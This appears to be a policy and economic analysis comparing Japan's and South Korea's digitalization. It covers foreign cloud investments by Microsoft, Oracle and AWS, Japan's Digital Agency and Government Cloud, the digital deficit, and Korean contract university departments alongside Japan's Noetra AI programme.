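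Microsoft could easily afford a Korean pledge of $1.1 billion a year, which would be less than 1% of its expected spending in 2026. The amount would not be unusual for the Korean market either. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest Another $5 Billion in South Korea Data Centers* (October 2025) reported a plan of about that size from a direct competitor, though over a longer period.

The calculation assumes that Microsoft invests in proportion to GDP, which it does not. Singapore and Thailand each have economies of a little under $600 billion, yet Microsoft pledged about five times as much to Singapore. South Korea would receive about $18 billion at Singapore's ratio of pledge to GDP and between $3 billion and $4 billion at Thailand's. The $4.4 billion figure gives a sense of scale, but it is not an amount Microsoft owed South Korea.

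GDP doesn't measure most of what a company considers when it decides where to build. A data centre needs land, a great deal of reliable electricity and paying customers, who do not have to live nearby. In its 2025 overview, Microsoft encouraged businesses to spread their work over several Asian regions and recommended new ones such as Indonesia's partly because they cost less. A Korean company could follow that advice for any data it may legally send abroad, and Microsoft would then earn Korean revenue from buildings in Indonesia. Microsoft can also earn foreign revenue from buildings in Korea, since it designed its newer Busan data centre to serve customers across the region.

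The calculation also counts South Korea's starting total as zero, which leaves out what Microsoft has spent in Busan and paid to KT. It leaves out chip sales too. Nvidia's AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory chip that comes mainly from SK hynix and Samsung, so part of whatever Microsoft spends on GPUs for Japan will reach South Korea without appearing in any pledge to the country. These sales benefit the two chip makers and their workers but do little for a hospital or start-up in Seoul that wants more computing power nearby.

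## A Korean magazine's assessment of Japan's digitalization

In April 2026 a Korean economic magazine used Microsoft's $10 billion pledge to assess how far Japan had digitalized. The article also discussed Japan's Digital Agency and visits by executives of Microsoft and Oracle, an American database and cloud company. It compared Japan with South Korea's university–industry model. The article does not appear in Korean or English searches, so its title, author and exact argument are unknown.

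Those themes suggest a favourable view that Japan is digitalizing quickly because it has an energetic government agency and American companies are eager to invest, though the magazine may have argued something else. The Digital Agency's record is better than Japan's reputation for fax machines suggests, although its largest project is late and has raised costs for many cities. The American investment is weaker evidence, because it shows that companies expect Japan to buy a lot of computing but not that Japan will use it well.

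A company may even invest heavily in a country because that country is behind in digitalization and still has a lot to buy. The "clear demand" Brad Smith described for Microsoft's services could exist in a digital leader or a latecomer. A new data centre doesn't by itself help someone who has to hand in a form at a city office.

International rankings put Japan well behind South Korea in digital government. In the United Nations' 2024 survey, South Korea came 4th and Japan 13th out of 193 countries. The gap was much wider in the OECD's 2023 index, where South Korea came first and Japan 31st out of 33. The UN weights telecom networks and education heavily, and Japan is strong in both, while the OECD looks at how governments organize their digital work and use their data. Japan's problem therefore seems to lie more in its administration than in its telecom networks, so the Digital Agency matters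 more to this question than Microsoft does.

### Why Japan founded the Digital Agency

*Digital Government in Japan*, by Takamatsu, Wakao and three colleagues, traces Japan's long effort to digitalize its government, from early IT infrastructure projects to the present agency. Four of the five work for the agency, so it is an insider's history. In 2001 the government set out to make Japan the world's most advanced IT nation within five years. Japan got fast broadband, but ministries and about 1,700 municipalities kept buying separate computer systems that often could not exchange data.

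The COVID-19 pandemic made the consequences of this obvious. In spring 2020 the government promised every resident 100,000 yen, and people with a My Number identity card could apply online. Municipal staff had to check those applications against their registers by hand, which was so slow that some cities stopped accepting them and asked people to apply by post. Meanwhile, doctors were reporting new infections to health offices by fax.

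Yoshihide Suga, who became prime minister in September 2020, made creating a digital agency one of his main policies. Parliament passed the necessary laws in May 2021, and the Digital Agency opened on 1 September with about 600 staff. Roughly a third came from private companies, which was unusual for a Japanese government body.

The prime minister formally heads Japan's Digital Agency, and a digital minister runs it. The agency can make recommendations that other ministries are legally required to respect, and it requests funding for many national computer systems in a single budget. Its *Priority Plan for the Advancement of a Digital Society* (2025), the government's main digital plan, serves as three plans required by law, which cover general digital policy, the government's own information systems, and the use of data by public bodies and companies.

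These powers are strongest over national ministries. Local governments run most of the services people use in person, such as resident registration, child benefits and local taxes, and they choose their own suppliers. The agency can write standards, negotiate contracts and offer technical help, but it cannot do the work for 1,700 town halls. It has even less control over private companies.

### The My Number card

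Japan gives every resident a 12-digit number, My Number, for tax, social security and disaster relief. The My Number card has a chip that lets the holder prove their identity online. People can use the card to file tax returns and print official certificates at convenience stores. Since March 2025, it can also hold their driving licence.

By early 2025 about 97 million people, or 78% of residents, held a card, compared with fewer than 40% when the agency opened. The government achieved this partly by offering up to 20,000 yen in shopping points to people who got a card and linked it to their health insurance and a bank account. It also stopped issuing ordinary health insurance cards in December 2024, which gave residents without one of the new cards a strong reason to apply.

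The rush caused mistakes. In 2023 the government disclosed that health insurers had linked more than 7,000 people's insurance records to someone else's number. Around 130,000 people, many of them children, appeared to have a relative's bank account registered as their own. The mistakes affected a tiny share of cardholders, but a patient whose doctor sees another person's prescriptions could be seriously harmed. Japan's privacy regulator issued formal guidance to the agency that September.

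Many people also had a card but didn't use it much. In mid-2025, patients used it for only about three in ten insurance checks at clinics and pharmacies. That share has surely risen, because the last old insurance cards expired in December 2025. The number of cards is a good measure of how many people could use digital services, but it overstates how many do.

### Local government systems

The agency's largest project is to replace local governments' separate computer systems with systems built to a common standard. The law behind it covers 20 core functions, including resident registration, taxation and child benefits.

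Under the old system, each city wrote its own specifications and paid a company to build or adapt software. Whenever parliament changed the rules for a benefit, hundreds of cities paid separately for much the same update. Under the new system, the ministries write one specification for each function, and software companies build products to fit it. When the law changes, the ministries revise the specification and each company updates its product once for all its customers. Cities can also switch companies more easily, since the new product has to do the same things.

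The government wanted local governments to finish moving their systems by March 2026, and many did not. The Digital Agency (2026) reported that "many systems" had moved in time and that it would help finish moving the late ones within about five years. In early 2025, the agency expected about 3,000 of about 34,600 systems, at around 550 local governments, to miss the deadline, and its later counts were higher.

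The common deadline was part of the problem because it sent nearly every local government to the same few software companies at once, in a country already short of engineers. Some suppliers told customers they could not finish in time, and others left the business. Large cities had a harder job because they had customized their old systems the most.

The cost has been a bigger disappointment. The government aimed to cut the running costs of these systems by 30% from their 2018 level. But in January 2025, an association of mid-sized cities published a survey in which members expected to pay 2.3 times as much on average after the move. Some of the increase may be temporary, for example where a city pays for old and new systems at the same time. Other causes will last longer, including cloud fees that American providers set in dollars, which became more expensive as the yen fell.

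### Other results

The agency has had more success with smaller projects. Hirdaramani's *Japan's Digital Agency research unit learns from overseas peers to drive change* describes the agency's nearly three-year campaign to end the use of floppy disks. By mid-2024, the government had scrapped more than 1,000 rules that required people to submit data on disks, leaving only one, on vehicle recycling.

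Floppy disks were an easy target, but the agency has also reviewed rules that require paper, a meeting or a visit by an inspector. The Digital Agency lists some of the results:

- Kimitsu, a city near Tokyo, inspects road bridges by drone, which has cut both the time and the cost.
- Minami-Soma, in Fukushima, checks from satellite images whether farmers have planted their crops.
- Koga, in Fukuoka, lets new mothers apply online for care after childbirth instead of coming to the counter.

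These are good changes, though they are single examples from the agency's own brochure, which does not give the number of cities that have copied them.

Businesses can now use one login, gBizID, for more than 251 government services that once required separate passwords. A shared office system of networks, computers and software serves 53,000 government employees at 18 agencies. Healthcare is at an earlier stage. About 600 municipalities planned to join a data network with hospitals and clinics in the 2026 fiscal year, and the agency planned to release a standard electronic medical record for small clinics that same year. South Korean clinics have used electronic records widely for many years, so a Korean reader might be surprised that the Japanese release was still to come.

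The agency was also due to begin a trial of GENAI, its in-house generative AI system, with more than 100,000 government employees in May 2026. It had built the system for its own staff only a year earlier, so this was a fast expansion, although improvements in officials' work are harder to measure than the number of people with access.

### The Government Cloud and Sakura's role in it

Ministries and local governments run their systems on the Government Cloud, a set of shared cloud services. The agency negotiates and signs the contracts with cloud providers so each town doesn't have to. It also restricts the use of data centres abroad and spreads data over several sites in Japan so that a city's records can survive an earthquake at one of them.

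By the end of December 2025, 1,648 of Japan's 1,788 local governments (92%), counting prefectures and Tokyo's wards, were using the Government Cloud. This is probably the agency's most impressive figure, since the service began only in the 2021 fiscal year. But a city counts as a user even if it has moved only one system, so the figure can be this high even though the standardization project is late.

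Nearly all of this runs on American technology. The agency chose Amazon's AWS and Google in 2021, then Microsoft and Oracle in 2022, and most local governments picked AWS. Critics asked why no Japanese company had qualified. Japanese companies fell short mainly because a single provider had to meet more than 300 technical requirements, and the American companies had spent years and enormous sums building services that met them.

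Sakura Internet, Microsoft's possible GPU partner, became the first Japanese provider for the Government Cloud in November 2023. The Digital Agency accepted it on the condition that it meet the remaining requirements by March 2026. Sakura has since met them, and the agency selected it for the 2026 fiscal year. The agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes Sakura's service as the only one in the Government Cloud developed in Japan.

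The agency is using Sakura's cloud in its GENAI trial, in which it plans to test AI models from five Japanese companies. It wants models that suit Japanese vocabulary and cultural values, and it hopes government use will help their developers. The trial gives Sakura a useful showcase, but it is a small part of the government's computing. Cities that have just moved to AWS, late and over budget, have little reason to move again soon.

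Sakura, Japan's only domestic government cloud provider, competes with Microsoft for government customers while discussing a plan to rent out GPUs through Microsoft's Azure. The two roles are compatible because a town storing its tax records needs a different service from a company training an AI model. If the plan goes ahead, however, Sakura will earn part of its revenue by supplying an American competitor.

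### Oracle's visit in April 2026

Oracle's chief executive, Michael Sicilia, visited Prime Minister Takaichi on 15 April 2026, twelve days after Brad Smith did. Judging by the date, this is the most likely match for the Oracle visit mentioned in the magazine.

Sicilia does not seem to have announced a new investment. *Michael Sicilia on investment in Japan*, a transcript on CEOInterviews, a website that collects executives' remarks, quotes him as "open to additional investment" and planning to discuss more projects with Japanese companies that week. The rough transcript also has him recalling "a billion dollar investment", probably a garbled reference to the $8 billion Oracle had pledged two years earlier.

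He had another reason to be in Tokyo, where Oracle was holding a conference for thousands of customers. At the event the next day, Oracle (2026) announced that Mizuho Bank, one of Japan's largest, had chosen its Autonomous AI Database and had already cut costs by moving to it. Chief executives routinely visit customers and pay their respects to prime ministers, so the visit is weak evidence that Japan is digitalizing unusually fast.

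Oracle's earlier pledge is firmer. On 17 April 2024, eight days after Microsoft promised Japan $2.9 billion, Oracle (2024) said it planned to invest more than $8 billion in cloud computing and AI in Japan over ten years. It also planned to expand its support staff there to help customers with digital sovereignty. Safra Catz, then chief executive, called the sum "our minimum investment" at a news conference in Tokyo, according to Jiji Press.

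Oracle's $8 billion covers ten years, so it averages $800 million a year. That is about a third of the $2.5 billion a year that Microsoft's $10 billion averages over four years.

Oracle has still been expanding quickly. Sicilia told Takaichi that the company was going from four data centres in Japan to more than 20. In July, *日本甲骨文擘劃 2027 年度 AI 戰略 深耕通信金融等四大產業* (吳, 2026) reported that Oracle's cloud had 16 regions in the country and that the company planned four more. Microsoft has two, but the counts don't measure relative size, because Oracle sells regions small enough to fit in three racks of servers.

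Many of these regions also belong to Oracle's partners. Oracle Alloy lets a Japanese company run Oracle's cloud technology in its own data centre, sell the service under its own name and deal with the customers. 吳 lists Nomura Research Institute, Fujitsu, NTT Data, SoftBank and NS Solutions as users of Alloy. SoftBank planned to open its version in eastern Japan in April 2026 and in western Japan that October, with staff in Japan managing all the data and systems. SoftBank is also preparing to offer its GPUs to Microsoft's customers.

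Alloy gives Japan more control than an ordinary American cloud does, because Japanese staff operate the machines and an American order to hand over data would be harder to carry out. But the software belongs to Oracle, and the partners pay to use it and depend on Oracle for updates.

In July 2026, Oracle was the front-runner to build Japan an air-gapped cloud, one with no connection to the internet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud*). The United States was pressing Japan to do more against Chinese hacking. If Oracle wins the contract, the reasons will be partly military and diplomatic, so not all American cloud business in Japan should be read as a sign of commercial demand.

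### Japanese companies

The Digital Agency's work covers only the public sector, and digitalization varies widely among Japan's private companies. A Korean market report, *일본 디지털 전환(DX) 전략과 새로운 진출 기회* (2024), cites a 2023 Japanese white paper in which 94.8% of large companies were working on digital transformation, compared with 39.6% of small ones. A company with only a modest project could count as "working on" it, but the gap still matters because small and medium-sized companies employ about 70% of Japan's private-sector workers.

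The report attributes Japan's slow digitalization to old computer systems and a shortage of IT specialists. These problems reinforce each other, since the engineers who keep a 30-year-old system running have no time to replace it. In contrast to the magazine's three themes, the report treats the slow pace as an opportunity for Korean companies to sell technology to Japan. So well before Microsoft's pledge, Korean observers already saw Japan as a market that needed help.

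Large companies have not finished digitalizing either. ASCII.jp's *顧客企業のビジネスを動かす「基幹系AI」を実現する 日本オラクルの2027年度戦略* reports that Oracle Japan's president, Toshimitsu Misawa, repeatedly told reporters at a July 2026 briefing that many of Japan's most critical systems still ran on companies' own machines and needed to move to the cloud soon. Misawa sells cloud services, so he has an incentive to call the move urgent. But he would gain nothing by inventing old systems that his customers do not have, and his account agrees with the Korean report.

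Misawa also estimated that labor makes up about 90% of the cost of a Japanese IT project, according to 吳. Japanese companies traditionally hire contractors to write custom software, much as the cities did, and then pay them for years to maintain it. Misawa pointed to KDDI as a better model. The telecom company moved critical systems to Oracle's cloud and put some of the savings into organizing its data and using AI.

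The best argument for treating foreign investment as good news for Japan's digitalization is that a country running short of engineers can rent ready-made services instead of building everything itself. But the new data centres will help only if companies replace their old systems, which takes several years and a willingness to change how people work.

### The digital deficit

Japan pays foreign companies much more for digital services than foreigners pay Japanese ones, a gap economists call its digital deficit. Forecasts put the deficit above 6 trillion yen for 2025, about three times the level of a decade earlier. That is roughly what foreign tourists spend in Japan minus what Japanese travellers spend abroad.

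The digital deficit has no official statistic, so analysts usually estimate it by adding up three items in the balance of payments, the official record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. These are computer and information services, which include cloud computing; certain copyright fees, which include software licences and video streaming; and a category of business services that includes both online advertising and ordinary consulting. The total is therefore approximate, and cloud computing is only part of it.

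Microsoft's pledge brings foreign money into Japan but doesn't directly offset the deficit, because statisticians record money for building a data centre separately from payments for the services it provides. For scale, the pledge averages about 400 billion yen a year, one-fifteenth of the 6 trillion yen deficit, and Oracle's averages about 130 billion at the same exchange rate.

| Transaction | Where it appears | Part of the digital deficit? |
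|---|---|---|
| Microsoft sends money to its Japanese subsidiary to build a data centre | Direct investment | No |
| The subsidiary imports GPUs | Trade in goods | No |
| The subsidiary pays a Japanese builder or power company | Nowhere, as both sides are in Japan | No |
| The subsidiary pays a Microsoft company abroad for software and services | Trade in services | Yes |
| The subsidiary earns a profit for its American owner | Investment income | No |

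Microsoft's investment will end after a few years, but customers will keep paying for software and services for as long as they use the data centre. Microsoft is investing $10 billion because it expects to earn back more, and much of what it earns will leave Japan.

A local data centre keeps a larger share of each customer's spending in the country, but the total amount going abroad can still rise. In an invented example, a Japanese company pays 100 million yen a year for cloud computing from Singapore, and 95 million of it goes abroad. If the provider opens a data centre in Tokyo, it will spend some of the fee on Japanese electricity, staff and maintenance, so perhaps only 60 million goes abroad. But the new service is faster and satisfies rules on where the company must keep its data, so the company may move more of its systems there. If it doubles its spending to 200 million yen, 120 million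 goes abroad, compared with 95 million originally.

In this example, payments abroad rise once spending grows by more than about 58% (95 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.58). Growth of that size is plausible in a country where many critical systems have yet to move to the cloud. Foreign data centres can thus both speed up Japan's digitalization and increase its digital deficit, and people's use of them would probably cause both effects.

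A larger deficit would not make the investment a mistake. Japan imports nearly all its oil, and few people think it should stop. If a hospital spends 10 million yen on an American cloud service and saves 30 million in staff time, Japan is better off, even though the 10 million adds to the deficit. Japan can also afford the payments, since it ran a current account surplus of about 29 trillion yen in 2024, mostly from income on its investments abroad.

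The more serious worry is that cities running their tax and benefit systems on AWS cannot easily leave if prices rise or the yen falls, as they have begun to discover. The payments also tend to weaken the yen slightly, because companies sell yen to buy the dollars they owe.

Japan's government is trying to limit this by paying for alternatives. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reported that the government would give the SoftBank-led group developing a Japanese AI model 387.3 billion of the planned 1 trillion yen in the 2026 fiscal year alone. Later payments depend on the group's progress. The first year's money nearly equals Microsoft's average yearly investment, so Japan is not relying only on American investors. But the group will need many GPUs to train its model, and if it buys them from Nvidia, a good part of the subsidy will also go abroad, though it will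 count as an import of goods rather than as part of the digital deficit.

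## South Korea's university–industry model compared with Japan's approach

The Korean magazine's article is unavailable, so it is unclear what it meant by South Korea's university–industry model or which country it considered better placed. In Korean official documents, the model's main elements are company-sponsored university departments, government-funded graduate schools, and joint research.

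South Korea's system is good at producing small groups of specialists, especially for chip makers. In Japan's biggest new AI programme, by contrast, the government is paying a company, Noetra, to build a Japanese AI model, largely with engineers who already work elsewhere. But Japanese universities do more than this contrast suggests, and South Korea also pays companies to build AI models.

### How sponsored departments work

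In South Korea, a company can pay a university to train its future staff in a "contract department". Under the 2024 rules of POSTECH, a private science university in Pohang, the sponsor funds students on the condition that it hires them, and can require a special curriculum. Sponsors can also pay for courses that retrain their existing staff, or fund places in ordinary departments for fields such as AI and big data.

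Under Education Ministry rules from May 2023, an ordinary department at the same university, called the "parent department", designs the curriculum and holds the classes instead of the sponsor. A chip maker can therefore ask for more teaching on manufacturing, but professors design the courses.

Universities have their own reason to like contract departments, which can admit students beyond the government's admission limits, which are strictest around Seoul.

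### Samsung's department at UNIST

UNIST, a state-funded science university in Ulsan, agreed in March 2023 to open a semiconductor department with Samsung Electronics. UNIST planned to admit 40 students a year from 2024 to 2028, with a possible extension. The five-year course combines a bachelor's degree with a master's. It trains people to make chips, including those used for AI, rather than to develop AI models.

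According to UNIST's *FAQ*, the university provides a basic scholarship for the first two years, and Samsung supports students from the third year if they have passed its recruitment test. Students can first take the test in the second half of their second year. Students who never pass get neither Samsung's scholarship nor a job there, but can still earn a degree.

UNIST's *Support* page lists the undergraduate scholarship as 6 million won a year, or about $4,000. UNIST is largely publicly funded, so taxpayers support these students before Samsung has committed to hiring any of them. It is unclear how UNIST and Samsung split the department's other costs.

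The recruitment test is a full hiring process. At KAIST, South Korea's best-known science university, a September 2024 briefing on Samsung's scheme set out these steps:

1. Samsung reviews written applications in March or September.
2. Applicants take an aptitude test or, for software jobs, a coding test.
3. Executives interview them, and they complete a personality questionnaire.
4. After a medical check, Samsung confirms the scholarship.
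5. The student does a six-week internship and, after graduating, joins the department where they did it.

Students from other departments cannot apply through this route, which is a real advantage over ordinary recruitment. UNIST's process is presumably similar.

The briefing's Korean term for the successful applicants literally means "loan scholarship students", which suggests that students who take the money and then turn down the job have to repay it. Such contracts typically also require graduates to stay with the employer for a set period.

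There are no graduate outcomes yet, because the students who entered in 2024 will finish in early 2029. The share who pass Samsung's test would be a useful early measure, but neither UNIST nor Samsung seems to have published it.

Samsung planned to have 490 graduates a year from seven such departments by 2029, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Agreement with Ulsan, Daegu, and Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology*. The same article puts demand for semiconductor workers at about 127,000 over ten years. At that rate, the departments would supply 4,900 people in a decade, or about 4% of the demand.

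#### Demand from students

Contract departments have become very hard to get into. Jeong (2026), in *Semiconductor Contract Departments See Record Popularity, Rivaling Medical Schools*, cited data from Jongro Academy, a private tutoring company, showing that students who entered semiconductor departments at five Seoul universities in 2026 averaged 96.2 points on the national entrance exam. That was slightly higher than the average for students entering natural sciences at Seoul National University, the country's most prestigious. The Asia Business Daily linked this to hiring by Samsung and SK hynix and to news of bonuses worth hundreds of millions of won.

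This is a recent change. In the 2023 admissions round, Jongro counted 73 successful applicants who turned down offers from four of these departments, which had 47 places in total. The universities had to admit students from their waiting lists, and many of those who declined probably chose medicine. Students seem to respond to chip makers' pay as much as to the guarantee of a job, so the departments could lose their appeal when the chip market next falls.

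Some applicants also misunderstand what they are applying for. The Financial News' *I thought it was a Samsung scholarship program* (July 2026) warned that many universities have both a contract department and a similarly named ordinary department that does not guarantee a job.

### Departments for small companies

Few small companies can afford to sponsor a department, so the state pays most of the cost. In March 2026 the Ministry of SMEs and Startups invited universities to open about 14 contract departments, around ten of them for AI in particular industries. The ministry's *2026년도 중소기업 인력양성대학 모집 공고* (2026) sets funding for each AI department at about 40 million won a semester for running costs and another 30 to 50 million won a year for practical projects.

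The ministry also helps pay the students' tuition for two years. For students from small companies, it covers 65% of a standard fee at master's or doctoral level and 85% for lower degrees. It covers 40% for students from mid-sized companies and 100% in a scheme where the company hires the student at the same time.

Without tuition, the ten AI departments would cost between 1.1 and 1.3 billion won a year, less than $1 million. A department with that budget cannot hire many professors or buy many GPUs.

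In another version, students work while they study, with jobs from the day they enter. The Asia Business Daily's *Employment Upon Admission* describes one example, a semiconductor and display department at the Korea University of Technology and Education that took its first 32 students in 2026. This arrangement suits people who want a wage immediately, though a student who dislikes the employer may find it hard to leave.

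교육부's *2026년 첨단산업 특성화대학 재정지원사업 계획(안)* (2025), an Education Ministry funding plan for universities that specialize in advanced industries, acknowledged that universities lacked the money to run courses built around industry's needs. It also described a continuing mismatch, in both numbers and skills, between graduates and jobs in chips, batteries and biotechnology.

### The AI graduate school at KAIST

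South Korea trains its AI researchers mainly in graduate schools. In March 2019 the science ministry chose KAIST, Korea University and Sungkyunkwan University to open the first three state-backed AI graduate schools, and it later raised the number to ten. Each could receive up to 19 billion won over ten years.

KAIST planned to admit 60 students a year, 40 for master's degrees and 20 for doctorates. If it received the full grant and filled every place, the state would pay about 32 million won ($21,000) per student. The professors decide what to teach, and students do not have to work for any company in return.

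The largest single contribution came from Kim Jae-chul, the founder of Dongwon Group, who promised KAIST 50 billion won for AI in 2020. This was more than two and a half times the maximum state grant, and KAIST named its AI school after him. A gift of that size lets a university hire professors who would otherwise go to technology companies, but other universities cannot count on finding such a donor.

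KAIST does not seem to publish how many of its graduates work in South Korea, at foreign companies or in universities abroad, so it is hard to judge what the state got for its money. Admission numbers are a poor substitute, since a graduate who moves to California adds little to the Korean workforce unless they return.

### Joint research

Companies and universities also do research together, usually with some public money. A company that pays for a project itself signs a contract with the university's industry–academic cooperation foundation, a separate legal body that handles research income and patents. In state research programmes, the government typically covers up to 75% of a small company's costs and up to 50% of a large one's.

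Outside Seoul, much of the money now goes through local governments. Under the Regional Innovation System & Education (RISE) programme, the central government subsidizes provinces and big cities, which add their own funds, according to an Education Ministry directive. A province with a battery factory can support battery research and training at its own universities. The ministry was already reorganizing the programme in April 2026, when it proposed larger regions and course sharing between universities.

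### Whether South Korea keeps its specialists

South Korea loses more AI specialists than it attracts. Stanford University's AI Index recorded a net loss of 0.36 specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2024. Germany gained 2.13 and the United States 1.07. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry calculated that this put South Korea 35th of the 38 OECD countries.

In December 2025 the Bank of Korea estimated that about 11,000 Korean AI specialists, or 16% of the total, worked abroad, while about 57,000 worked at home. Pay is a likely reason, since the bank found that AI skills raised wages by about 6% in South Korea and 25% in the United States.

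These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Both sources rely on LinkedIn, which many Koreans use only when they want a job at a foreign company. Some of the people abroad trained there, so they are not a loss from Korean universities. Even on the Bank of Korea's figures, about five in six specialists work in South Korea.

Contract departments should do better than AI graduate schools at keeping graduates, since their students have a job waiting and may have to repay money if they refuse it. But they mostly keep chip engineers at Samsung and SK hynix. A start-up in Seoul that needs someone to train a language model gains little from them and may lose good students to the chip makers.

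### Japan's joint AI company

The joint company that SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda set up in April 2026 is now called Noetra. Each took a stake of more than 10%, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*, so Digital Today's figure of 10% was slightly low. Noetra now has 44 investors, including suppliers to carmakers, steel companies, banks and insurers.

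Noetra aims to build "physical AI", which can control robots and other machines. Japan is strong in robotics and has decades of factory data, which companies do not want to send abroad. The Decoder reported that Noetra would process all data in Japan, partly at a data centre SoftBank is building in a former Sharp display factory near Osaka.

#### The 1 trillion yen programme

The money, up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion), comes from NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research. On 30 June 2026 the industry ministry announced that it had selected Noetra's group, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*.

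NEDO is commissioning the work, which normally means it pays the full cost. NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the programme's basic plan, justifies this by the huge initial cost of GPUs and the uncertain market for a general Japanese model. Outside experts will test the model every year, compare it with progress elsewhere and advise on whether to continue. The government could use these reviews to end the project, although it may be reluctant to do so with 44 corporate backers involved and hundreds of billions of yen already spent.

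Noetra will publish its trained models within Japan during the programme so other Japanese companies can adapt them. It plans to start with a model for language and reasoning, then add images, video and sound by the 2028 fiscal year. By the 2030 fiscal year it wants a model that understands physical space well enough to guide machines.

Noetra plans to build its own installation of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, with construction starting in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. That is only nine months before NEDO's interim target in March 2029. Until the new GPUs are running, Noetra will rent computing from providers based in Japan.

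Noetra also has its engineers on loan from its member companies, the AI developer Preferred Networks and AIST, a national research institute. This is much faster than training new ones, which matters in AI. But Japan is short of such engineers, so companies such as NEC and Sony have fewer of them during the loans.

### What Japanese universities contribute

Noetra's project has some university involvement. AIST, which shares the state contract, will lead research on theory and model design together with research institutes in Japan and abroad, according to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. Noetra's participants also include the Matsuo Institute, a company with close ties to Yutaka Matsuo's AI laboratory at the University of Tokyo.

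Matsuo's career shows how closely Japanese universities, companies and government can work together without contract departments. *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (松尾, 2025) lists his posts as professor, outside director of SoftBank Group and chair of the government's AI Strategy Council. His laboratory also supports AI start-ups. Such personal links can work quickly, but they favour the University of Tokyo over regional universities that lack them.

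Japanese academics have built models too. The National Institute of Informatics, which serves universities across the country, leads a group called LLM-jp. In 2024 it released a model with 172 billion parameters. Researchers can study how the group made it, which they cannot do with most commercial models.

Japan has aimed for breadth in teaching AI. Its 2019 AI strategy called for all students at universities and technical colleges, about 500,000 a year, to learn the basics of mathematics, data science and AI by 2025. About half were to learn to apply them in their own field. A short introductory course may help an accountant or nurse use AI sensibly, though it is not enough to train an AI engineer. Microsoft also aims to train a million people in Japan, mainly those already at work.

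Japanese officials have also taken an interest in the Korean system. In March 2025 the state-run Japan Science and Technology Agency published the report *Semiconductor Human Resource Development Measures and Activities in Korea*.

In August 2025, South Korea's government chose five teams, led by companies such as Naver and LG, to develop Korean AI models with public support. South Korea and Japan use many of the same methods, and the clearest difference is that South Korea has university departments that train students for one employer.

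### Training compared with data centres

| Project | Who pays | What it supplies | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's department at UNIST | UNIST, then Samsung | Up to 40 chip engineers a year | From 2029 |
| KAIST's AI graduate school | The state and a donor | Up to 60 AI specialists a year | Since the early 2020s |
| Noetra | The Japanese state and investors | A Japanese AI model | In stages to fiscal 2030 |
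| Microsoft's pledge to Japan | Microsoft | Mostly computing to rent | 2026 through 2029 |

Ranking the two approaches makes little sense because they address different shortages. South Korea's success at training engineers does not give it the computing that Microsoft promised Japan. A hospital in Seoul that hires two KAIST graduates to build a system that reads X-rays still needs GPUs. Microsoft's data centres will not give Japan enough engineers either, so a robot maker in Nagoya may have plenty of GPUs nearby and nobody who can use them well.

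If all ten Korean AI graduate schools received the maximum grant, the state would spend 190 billion won, or about $126 million, over ten years. Japan's programme for Noetra is about 50 times as large. GPUs cost far more than teaching, so the difference does not show how much each country cares about AI.

A lack of foreign data centres is probably easier to live with than a shortage of AI engineers. A Korean company can usually rent computing capacity in Tokyo within minutes, but hiring an experienced AI engineer takes longer. However, an engineer, unlike a data centre in Osaka, can leave for California.

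More computing capacity might persuade some researchers to stay in South Korea, since they need GPUs for their work. But university laboratories usually lack the money to rent GPUs, and a nearby Microsoft data centre would not change that. Grants like the $10 million Microsoft promised the University of Tokyo in 2024 would help more.

Some Japanese commentators thought South Korea was pulling ahead. In June 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent five days in South Korea, where he met the heads of Hyundai Motor Group, LG and Naver, but did not visit Japan. The Asia Business Daily's *While He Made Time for Korea* reported shock in Japan's technology industry and asked how many Japanese AI companies were left "to discuss innovation with". Huang was visiting business partners, so his trip is weak evidence about either country's universities.

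## Foreign AI investment in South Korea up to December 2026

South Korea has also attracted foreign AI investment. Amazon's AWS promised the country $9 billion in 2025 and is building a data centre in Ulsan with SK Group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have signed agreements with Korean companies, although these are mostly non-binding or concern the sale of chips. Microsoft is pursuing a third data centre in Busan but still has not announced a total investment for the country.

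None of the reasons commonly given for Microsoft's choice explains by itself why AWS made a large pledge to South Korea and Microsoft did not. Those reasons are the size of the Korean market, a shortage of electricity, and security rules for government cloud services, and all three apply to AWS as well.

### Amazon's two pledges

SK Group and AWS announced a data centre in Ulsan on 20 June 2025 and broke ground that August. They put the cost at about 7 trillion won ($5.1 billion), of which AWS would pay $4 billion. The first 41 megawatts (MW) should open in late 2027 and the full capacity of about 100 MW in 2029. The centre was still under construction in November 2026, according to Newsway's *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?* (2026), a Korean overview of foreign companies' plans.

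AWS made its second pledge on 29 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju. AWS chief executive Matt Garman met President Lee Jae Myung and promised another $5 billion by 2031 for data centres in Incheon and Gyeonggi, the areas around Seoul.

These are comparable plans of the kind that Microsoft lacks. They are also roughly in proportion to what AWS is spending in Japan, where its $14 billion plan runs from 2023 through 2027:

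- Japan: $14 billion ÷ 5 years = $2.8 billion a year
- South Korea: $9 billion ÷ 7 years ≈ $1.3 billion a year

AWS's yearly rate in South Korea is thus about 46% of its rate in Japan, and South Korea's economy is about 44% the size of Japan's. The close match is partly coincidence, since AWS will not spend evenly and the two periods only partly overlap. AWS may also be counting some spending twice, because it had an older plan to invest 7.85 trillion won in South Korea by 2027. Still, AWS is one of Microsoft's main rivals and has made large pledges to both countries.

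### OpenAI, Anthropic and other agreements

OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK on 1 October 2025. They mainly concerned memory chips for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and set a target of up to 900,000 wafers (discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month. If OpenAI buys close to that many, South Korea will earn a great deal from exports, but the chips will mostly go into data centres abroad.

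OpenAI also agreed to look into building data centres in South Korea, with SK in the southwest and with Samsung in Pohang, on the east coast. The companies gave no binding sum. More than a year later, Newsway still described OpenAI as in talks with both.

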